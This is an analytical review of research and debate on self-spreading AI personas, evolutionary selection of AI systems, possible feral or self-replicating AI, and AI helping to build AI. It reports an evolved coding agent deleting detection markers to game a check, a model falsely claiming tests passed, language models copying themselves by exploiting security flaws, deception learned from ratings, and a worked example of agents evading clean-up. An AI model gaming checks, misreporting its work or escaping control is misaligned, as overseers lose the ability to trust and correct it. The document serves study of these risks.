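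An experiment with AI agents helps to explain the resemblance. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. They had a language model write many versions of such ideas, then repeatedly kept and varied the ones that spread best. The resulting versions were full of talk about consciousness, persistence and resonance, much like the spiral posts.

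Most of the resemblance was there before any selection. When the researchers had the model write new versions without selection, themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of them, compared with 99% of the selected versions, and the language of resonance appeared in 29%, compared with 22%. Other models mostly showed the same tendency. Selection may still favour these themes a little, since removing them made the ideas spread somewhat less well on average.

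### Douglas on what gets copied

Lopez regards the persona as the agent in these cases and the language model as the material it runs on. Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, concludes that the replicator, meaning the thing that gets copied, is the underlying pattern of text or ideas, which can exist in models, people and web pages. On this view, the persona is more like a symptom, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. The two views are compatible because the persona can be the agent even if the pattern is what spreads.

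Douglas made the basic selection argument in March 2025, just before the surge that Lopez describes. In the argument, two AI characters both believe they are conscious. One says so and asks users to spread the word, while the other denies it and asks them to delete the conversation. People will hear only about the first, and discussions of it will shape what users expect and what later models learn, even if neither character understands this process.

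A persona's sincerity therefore doesn't show that the pattern behind it is harmless. A persona may honestly want peace and friendship while belonging to a pattern that spreads by consuming its users' time. In one exchange that Lopez decoded, two personas agreed on rules against violence, then drew up a plan for spreading their message that included three posts a day on X and a daily Reddit comment. A persona that appears to suffer, or really does, may also spread better because people respond to distress. Douglas recommends judging the pattern by its effects, without ignoring what personas say.

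Biologists expect a parasite's virulence to depend on how it travels, and Douglas applies this to four routes.

| Route | Comparable route in biology | Expected harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | Close contact between hosts | Low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| A user who posts the pattern online | An animal that carries a disease | Higher, because the user only has to stay well enough to post |
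| Text that enters a future model's training data | Contaminated surroundings | Potentially the highest, because the text remains whatever happens to the user |
| Messages between AIs | Close contact between AIs | Unclear, because nothing selects against harm to people |

These expectations follow the same logic as the small model. The term h stays in the denominator when a pattern depends on a long relationship with a user, but drops out when the pattern spreads through text left in training data. Without h, greater harm would not reduce the pattern's spread. Selection would favour greater harm only if it increased that spread, perhaps because a user's public breakdown attracts attention.

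There is some evidence that the last two routes exist. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers, and that language models later presented it to users as real. A false idea may therefore reach later models without being widespread. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes messages between AIs on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent, the assistant to a Muslim household, introduced the Arabic term *ikhlas* (acting with sincerity), and another agent popularised it across the site. Neither example shows that being harmful helped an idea spread.

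### The predictions in late 2026

Douglas made four predictions and named some evidence that would count against them.

*Strains will specialise by route.* Within about a year, some strains should be suited to long private relationships and others to rapid public spread, and the two kinds should attract different people. Douglas called this the most falsifiable prediction. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, and if the same personas spread by several routes, the parasite comparison would be less useful.

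The evidence so far mostly counts against separate strains. TechRepublic describes similar language and themes across unrelated accounts and different companies' models. In Lopez's cases from 2025, the same dyads often combined several routes, such as running a community while writing for future training data. Nobody appears to have looked systematically for separate strains, though, so inconspicuous ones could have gone unnoticed. Strains suited to private relationships would be especially hard to find in public posts.

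*Behaviour will be stable, and decoration will change.* Features that help a pattern spread, such as asking for continuity or AI rights, should persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols should drift or be replaced. The behaviour has persisted, but this is a weak test because Lopez had observed it before Douglas wrote. The decoration has not obviously changed. In August 2026, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* still described the spiral as the central motif in communities interested in AI sentience, though it cited Lopez's work from the previous year. Douglas had allowed that the spiral might help patterns spread, and the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues modestly supports this.

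*Patterns will evolve around countermeasures.* If companies trained models against spiral content or blocked it, subtler versions should appear, perhaps within months. There is no clear public case of this yet. The nearest evidence is from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions. The warning made the agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to evolve ideas that could get past it. A longer or better search might find ideas that do, but this defence did not fail quickly.

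Douglas predicted that harm would split into two groups, with more very mild cases, continued severe ones and fewer in between, but was particularly unsure about this. Checking it would require measurements of harm across a representative group of users, which nobody has published.

The number of cases did fall. CivAI reports that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals since August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, a moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk estimated that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, though this was an impression rather than a count. Many people lose interest in a hobby within a few months, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

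Some commenters concluded that GPT-4o's training had caused the phenomenon, and that seeds and spores were mostly "window-dressing". The timing supports this view, but GPT-4o soon came back for paying users, so its first withdrawal was a poor test of it. Its final removal in February 2026 would be a better test if anyone has counted cases before and after.

### Why evolution may not be the right model

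Natural selection needs many rounds of copying to produce much change. Douglas acknowledges that if a pattern takes days or weeks to pass from one user to the next, and few people are susceptible, there may have been too few generations for strains to separate. At two weeks per generation, there were only about 20 between February and December 2026. A variant with a 10% advantage that began at 1% of the population would have reached about 6%. Spread through training data is far slower, because each generation requires a new model. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) also reports that many spiralist accounts drew little or no engagement, and posts that nobody reads can't spread the pattern, except perhaps through a future training set.

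The patterns also mix and change more freely than genes do. A user can paste parts of two seeds together and ask a chatbot to rewrite the result, so a strain may not last long enough to adapt. Douglas guesses that a strong sense of identity would make personas harder to combine.

When Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along chains of agents, some changed a great deal without spreading any less. One began as advocacy for AI rights but lost its position on rights along the way, leaving mostly the invitation to treat the next mind as real and pass the message on. This supports Douglas's view that a persona's stated beliefs and the pattern's ability to spread can vary independently, and it makes distinct, stable strains less likely.

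An AI can also improve a message by reasoning about its audience, without waiting for random variants to succeed or fail. Douglas lists this as a reason biological predictions might be wrong, since it could make adaptation faster and more directed. Advertising may be a better comparison than parasitism, at least for capable models.

Another objection, from a reader of Lopez's post, is that people who spread these texts believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, so the behaviour is misguided altruism rather than parasitism. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christians as the hosts of an infectious text without mentioning what Christians believe. People spread an idea because of what they think about it, so a theory that leaves out their beliefs can't predict which ideas will spread.

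Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite if its host consents. An ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Lopez also thought that many users were acting partly from a sense of self-importance that the AI had encouraged. Lopez is right about consent under the biological definition, which counts only gains and losses. But it is much harder to show that someone who enjoys writing manifestos with a chatbot is harmed than to show that the ant is, since the ant dies. The word "parasite" doesn't apply to the cases that Lopez considers harmless friendships. The reader's point about prediction also stands, and it matters for treatment because people who hold a false belief can change their minds. Users described doing so in posts to Lopez's communities, including one who dropped the belief after a newer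 Claude model challenged the claims of the user's ChatGPT persona.

Developers can also change the environment much faster than most hosts can. They can filter training data, limit a chatbot's memory or withdraw a model. Douglas notes that frequent model updates may wipe out many patterns before they adapt. Developers have less control over open-weight models, where Lopez expects personas to continue even if the major companies suppress them.

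AI agents can talk each other out of spreading a harmful idea, a defence with no close parallel among warblers. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had received the warning often persuaded infected agents they met to delete the idea from their files, so resistance could spread from agent to agent too. In the same experiments, harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. On Moltbook, the team found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas but no sign of a very successful one.

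## Are AI systems being domesticated, or could they start to evolve on their own account?

A self-spreading idea can pass from one AI agent to another without any person choosing it, but AI models have so far spread almost entirely because people trained, sold, downloaded or adapted them. Biologists usually call a population *domesticated* if humans control which of its members reproduce, and *feral* if it escapes that control. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. AI models are clearly domesticated for now, but researchers disagree about how safe that makes them and how long it will last.

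### The argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. "Selfish" here means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, and it implies no intent. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over somebody's job often is too.

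AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks argues that competition will make the selection hard to resist. For example, a firm that uses AI to write its adverts might check every one at first, stop checking after a year without mistakes, and later let the AI manage the budget too, because rivals that have done so move faster. Competing countries face the same pressure. Careful developers can't prevent this on their own, since others will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete theirs.

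Scruples put an AI at a disadvantage because they remove options. An AI instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when nobody is looking. Being hard to remove is also an advantage. A system built into all of a company's daily operations is more likely to still be there in five years than one that is easy to switch off, whether or not it has any wish to survive.

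Many animals evolved to cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would evolve to cooperate with people. Animals mostly help partners who can help them in return, relatives who share their genes, and members of their own group. People would have little to offer a far more capable AI, and AI systems resemble one another much more than they resemble us, so the same mechanisms might lead them to cooperate with each other instead.

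Hendrycks cites history as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to neural networks, which performed better but made decisions that nobody could fully explain. This shift is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. The selfish AI systems that Hendrycks describes are a forecast, and he accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent them.

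### Who controls reproduction?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions define it so broadly that dog breeding qualifies. But the observation that natural selection produces selfish creatures comes mainly from the wild, where nobody chooses which creatures breed. Boudry and Friederich call this kind of selection *blind*.

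Under blind selection, whatever leaves more copies becomes more common. For an animal, leaving copies nearly always requires staying alive and getting food, so self-preservation evolves repeatedly. Under domestication, an animal has offspring only if the breeder lets it. People have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which result to expect from AI. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but think it is crucial to what selection produces.

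Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild. Developers also try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which should put those traits at a disadvantage. But domestication doesn't make a system safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while controlling every copy. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

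Competition between breeders need not change that. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents ruin reputations. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about nuclear power.

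Competition rewards safety where customers can see failures and know whom to blame. Air crashes are obvious, but the shopkeeper with the faulty spreadsheet may never learn that the sales tax is wrong. Boudry and Friederich give two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft. It has so many uses that nobody can list its possible failures in advance, and engineers poorly understand its inner workings. They don't see why either problem would favour selfishness in particular.

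### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, viral evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry joined the debate with a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. These scenarios correspond closely to domesticated and feral evolution.

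Some of their evidence about ecosystems comes from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and Ray set them no goal. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, recounts how parasites evolved that skipped the demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Tierra shows that programs far too simple to have aims can evolve to exploit one another, and neither side disputes this.

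Müller's team accept that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they disagree with Boudry and Friederich about whether the breeders can stay in charge. People select cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps them escape human control. But people select AI systems for cognitive ability, which Müller's team describe as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

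Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and that the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. In Boudry's view, a drive to dominate appears only if somebody programs it directly or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it.

Chess programs show that ability and ambition are separate. But their ability is of no use outside chess, whereas language models have become better at recognising tests, which weakens human control whatever their motives. Motives also seem able to arise in a third way, besides being programmed or evolving through generations of blind selection. The copies of o3 that increasingly sided with their grader acquired that tendency through ordinary reinforcement learning. Siding with a grader is far from wanting to dominate, but the way the tendency arose means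 that Boudry's list of causes is incomplete.

### Do many breeders add up to blind selection?

Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, whereas "domestication" suggests one farmer with one herd. Müller's team think the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of breeders, who often had no plan. Dogs diversified because breeders wanted different things. People's different tastes should likewise make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

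The people who select AI systems want different things, but they also share some preferences, and these don't cancel out. Most enjoy approval and dislike the trouble of switching to another product, so thousands of separate choices can push in one direction without anyone intending the result. Similarly, dog owners wanted all sorts of sizes and coats, but hardly any wanted a dog that would bite them. Darwin used the term unconscious selection for cases where people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich describe unconscious selection as an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, so having many careless breeders differs only in degree from having none.

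Müller's team also object that the developer is only the first of several selectors. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or for getting past filters, and attackers for skill at attacking. Suppose a developer's tests cut the share of models with some manipulative behavior from 10% to 2%, and people downstream then copy those models 1.5 times as often as the rest. Each round of copying multiplies the odds that a model has the behavior by 1.5, so the share rises to about 9.4% after four rounds and 13.4% after five, above the original 10%. Whether this happens in practice depends on how often people test later versions and whether the behavior helps models spread.

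Boudry accepts that later selectors may choose harmful traits, but says that this is still breeding. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from the companies' desire for profit. Calling cigarettes selfish would be like claiming that poodles' genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs. This is a fair point about responsibility, and it affects the remedy, because a government can fine a tobacco company but can't fine a virus that evolves on its own.

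The distinction between domestication and independent evolution doesn't affect which traits spread, because the Price equation has no term for why a copy was made. Hendrycks expects systems to last longer if people are reluctant to switch them off. Protests over GPT-4o had that effect, even though humans were still doing the selecting and the model had no known wish to survive. OpenAI still controlled the model, as a breeder controls its stock, and eventually retired it.

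### Deception that breeders cannot see

Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on the whole machinery of life. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, apply the same limit to AI. They expect people to evaluate complex systems by their behaviour without understanding what produces it, and therefore to miss rare but catastrophic failures.

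Suppose a model fails disastrously on one task in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that it was true of all domestication until recently. For millennia, breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. Breeding has sometimes gone wrong. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene. An accident with a widely used AI model could affect many more people at once than a bad potato crop. But AI developers can already look inside a model to some extent.

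A domesticated AI system might also deceive the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would have reason to hide its selfishness if it understood how people were selecting it. But this argument may assume what needs explaining, because such an AI is already selfish. For natural selection to be the cause, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish in each of many generations without their developers noticing and pushing back. Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect that.

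This is a strong reply to the idea that selection by itself would create a scheming AI. It is a weaker reply to the concern that AI systems will learn to deceive because deception earns good ratings. Wen and colleagues trained models to argue convincingly. Nothing suggests that these models had selfish aims beforehand, and they became more misleading within one training run, not over many generations.

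Boudry would call this only the appearance of deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't intend to fool anyone, but its genes spread when the trick works. Boudry argues that a language model has no such feedback after release, since its future propagation doesn't depend on fooling people. This argument seems hasty, because training on human approval strengthens patterns that fool the rater, and customers renew partly based on how well a system seems to work. Both processes provide the feedback Boudry asks for, although what benefits may be a pattern inside the network rather than the whole model.

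Boudry also attributes much apparent deception to storytelling, because a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. That may well explain Claude Opus 4's description of a secret paperclip goal. The explanation is less reassuring about Mythos 5, whose target was real. Boudry grants that a good imitation of deceptive people is worrying enough.

### What does retraining remove?

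Boudry expects deception to lower an AI system's fitness, because laboratories "invariably" respond by retraining the model and selecting against deception in later releases. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that companies are competing to improve alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests, and concludes that domestication is working as promised.

"Invariably" is too strong, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra showed. Higher scores could also mean either that retraining removed deception or that it removed only the deception that tests detect. The same doubt applies to the Claude models that followed Mythos 5.

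Dog breeders can spot faults more easily than AI developers can. A dog can't work out that it is at a dog show, and its owner lives with it for years, so the owner will usually find out if it bites. Domestication works much as Boudry describes when a fault shows up in ordinary use and embarrasses the company, as GPT-4o's flattery did. For faults that rarely show up, the higher scores would be better evidence for Boudry's view if they held up on tests that models could not recognise and developers had never trained against.

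### Could some systems go feral?

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. Boudry and Müller's team both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They agree that blind selection among such agents would be dangerous, and disagree mainly about how close it is and how bad the results would be.

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller's team wrote in April that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. By July, the team had added evidence from two studies. In a 2025 study, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions. In a 2026 study, language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by finding and exploiting security flaws in other computers. Müller and colleagues say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that the abilities make a move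 to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Copying is only one of the requirements for evolution. The copies would also have to keep running on computers that somebody else pays for, differ in ways that affect how well they spread, pass those differences on, and avoid removal for many rounds of copying. Müller and colleagues cite no population of AI systems that does all of this. Variation may be the hardest requirement to meet by accident, because computers copy files almost perfectly. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses don't mutate. But an AI agent could rewrite its own code or borrow somebody else's. Müller and colleagues compare such borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages.

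Their best-known warning is that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI would select for whatever gets around the controls, just as widespread antibiotic use selects for bacteria that survive it. Suppose a million self-copying agents are at large and 100 of them have a feature that hides them from a clean-up program. In each round, the program deletes 99% of the ordinary agents and 10% of the resistant ones, and then every survivor copies itself once.

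| Round | Ordinary agents | Resistant agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 19,998 | 180 | 20,178 |
| 2 | 400 | 324 | 724 |
| 3 | 8 | 583 | 591 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The clean-up appears to work well for three rounds, but by the third nearly all the remaining agents are resistant. Their number passes a million in the sixteenth round.

Müller's team say that control will select for resistance unless it is 100% effective, but imperfect control can still succeed. If the program deleted 60% of the resistant agents in each round, the survivors' copies would not make up the loss, and the resistant agents would die out too, unless a better-hidden variant appeared first. If there were no resistant agents at the start and every copy were exact, the program would delete nearly all the agents within four rounds. A defender therefore has good reason to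 act early, while there are few agents and little variety among them. The evasive digital organisms that Ofria studied fit this comparison better than they fit domestication, because they copied themselves and Ofria removed only the ones his test caught.

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics but expects an arms race without a permanent winner. People have fought computer viruses for decades, including some that alter their own code, and defenders have always caught up before the damage became truly catastrophic. Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down feral ones, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The outcome would be different, in Boudry's view, only if one system improved too fast for anyone to respond.

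The point about parasites holds only while the parasite needs its host. Feral AI systems would need people to keep the computers and power stations running, but the protection this gives people would weaken if machines took over the maintenance. Müller's team cite cyanobacteria as an example of destruction without any such limit. These early microbes lived on sunlight, and the oxygen they released made much of the planet hostile to older forms of life.

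How AI systems behave after escaping human control may also depend on the traits they start with. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs are not wolves. They still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because humans shaped their ancestors. Escaped AI systems would presumably start out with the docility their developers trained into them. How long they kept it would depend on whether docile systems made fewer copies of themselves than other systems did.

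The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution also harms people, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, but accepts that irreversible catastrophes may deserve a special rule.

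Szathmáry's team want humans to have absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Open-weight models are already beyond such control, although people still do the copying. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how capable a whole deployment, including the agents and tools around a model, is of evolving.

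Boudry and Friederich suggest that if humans lost control of advanced AI systems, the systems might plan their own evolution and decide which features to keep. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates three processes that such systems could combine: Darwinian selection among variants; Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit what their predecessors learned; and agent-directed evolution, in which agents decide where to search for improvements. Boudry and Friederich see little reason for a superintelligent AI to leave its future to blind selection. If they are right, Hendrycks's argument would not apply to such an AI, but the AI would replace people as the breeder, and the result would depend on which traits it selected for.

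## What changes when AI systems help to build other AI systems?

AI systems already do part of the work of developing other AI systems, although people still direct it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on a large set of tasks, rating each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In an earlier version of the test, the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated results show that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

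Reinforcement learning has made models much better at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

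METR estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

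Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to speed up for the pace of AI progress to double. Some progress comes from using more computing power for training, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough guess to ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If it is about right, the same people oversee roughly ten times as much work, and each decision gets about a tenth of the attention unless AI does some of the overseeing.

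An AI system can help build another by proposing changes, grading candidates or supplying training data. Proposals determine which variants are available to choose from. Grades determine which variants succeed, so they set fitness. Training data affect what successors inherit, which the Price equation represents in its transmission term. One model can do all three in the same project.

### Proposing changes

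The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. For most changes to an AI system, nobody can produce such a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether each change helped.

Their system evolves coding agents. An agent here is a language model plus the code around it, which supplies its tools, instructions and way of working. The model that rewrote the code was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its weights never changed, so all the evolution took place in the surrounding code. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then went as follows:

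1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score improves an agent's chances, and so does having few working children, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent analyses records of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The program tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
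4. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The program discards the others.

The first agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task, with a language model picking the best one.

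These gains carried over to other tasks and to a newer model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, which had played no part in its selection. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original code. Selecting on a score made the agent more useful here, probably because writing code that works was easier than faking it.

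An agent that studies its own failures can aim its changes at them, whereas mutations in nature arise without regard to what an organism needs. This helps explain why 80 children were enough. But selection can act only on changes the model proposes, so if the model doesn't detect some kind of fault, no child is likely to fix it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. When the original agent wrote every change, improvement soon tapered off. When they dropped the archive and always modified the latest version, a bad change held back all later versions. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, so a rule of keeping only improvements would have ended that lineage.

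### The agent that removed the markers

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During very long tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, when it had not run them. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers around records of real tool use. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. The score was an average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

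One agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Its lineage had first improved the records of tool use, then tried ways of removing invented results. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had deleted the markers the check looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The check therefore found nothing, although the model could still invent test results.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because agents did this kind of gaming more often when they could see it. The agent may therefore not have known that its change would defeat the check. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which could have been ordinary tidying. The agent's intent did not affect selection, because an agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score. Other things being equal, the agent that broke the check was therefore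 more likely to become a parent than the one that reduced the fault.

The check was weak because it relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. Employees are in a similar position when they keep the records their manager uses to judge them. But the archive preserves every change to the code, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to its cause.

People chose the benchmarks in all these experiments. Boudry therefore considers the Darwin Gödel Machine a case of breeding, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry's description fits the 2025 system better. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, and ran everything in isolation with time limits. They found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour, but warned that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment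 over generations.

Later systems leave more of the process to AI. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a score for an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with mediocre results of its own can therefore succeed if its descendants perform well.

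### Grading candidates

The reward models used in RLHF are AI graders trained to predict human choices. Developers now often skip the human ratings and have a general-purpose language model choose the better of two answers. The overseer is then another AI, which can rate highly quite different things from those a person would, as with the defect-finding system that picked up the vocabulary its judge rated highly.

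*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was an early demonstration that language models can favour their own writing when they act as judges. The researchers had models summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. The models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. They could also tell their own summaries from others' more often than chance, and when the researchers trained them to get better at this, their preference for their own work grew.

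A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using questions with verifiable answers. Much of the preference was justified, because stronger models gave more correct answers and also judged more accurately. But when a strong model's own answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to prefer it anyway. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem.

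The bias extends to models that resemble the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. A company that uses its current model to grade candidates for the next one may therefore favour candidates that resemble the current model, even if nobody intends it. The traits they share are then more likely to be selected.

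A model can also learn how an AI grader scores answers more easily than it can learn how a group of people does, because people have different weaknesses and a single grader makes the same mistakes every time. If the grader is a copy of the model, the model can use its own evaluations to guess which answers will score well.

The worst case is a fault that neither the AI that writes a program nor the AI that grades it can detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI writes 100 faulty programs, and that 30 of the faults come from a misunderstanding shared by the grader, which is built from the same model. The grader catches none of these 30 and 95% of the other 70, so about 34 faulty programs get through. A human reviewer who catches 60% of both kinds would let 40 through, so the AI is the better choice if there is only one reviewer.

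Here, the human is the better second reviewer. Another copy of the grader still misses about 30 faulty programs, while the human misses about 13. If the grader's verdicts serve as rewards, training treats those 30 programs as correct and reinforces the misunderstanding that produced them. The share of programs the grader passes rises towards 100% as the other faults disappear.

Developers can discover a shared misunderstanding of this sort if they have a trustworthy answer to compare with, but for some research decisions they barely have one. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, labelled with experienced researchers' preferences, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the labels at most 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatches reflect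 disagreement among the experts.

### Supplying training data

Developers train new models on text from existing ones, partly because it is cheap and partly because a strong model's answers are good examples. A new model can pick up a visible habit by imitating this text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that traits can also pass through data in which no reader would find them.

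In their best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers and filtered out anything that wasn't in the required format. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on these lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had learned to behave badly from examples of insecure code. The model trained on its numbers gave some harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

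The transfer generally requires the teacher (the model that writes the data) and the student (the model that trains on it) to start from the same base model. It mostly failed when their base models differed. To explain why, Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified case. If teacher and student begin with identical weights and the teacher's weights then change slightly, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. A slight change in weights affects the model's output throughout, and training can most easily reproduce those effects in a student with the same starting weights by changing its weights in a similar way.

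A company meets this condition if it builds each version from the same base, using data that the last version wrote, and reading that data for suspicious content would not be enough to keep a trait out of the new version. A company that buys data from a competitor usually doesn't meet the condition.

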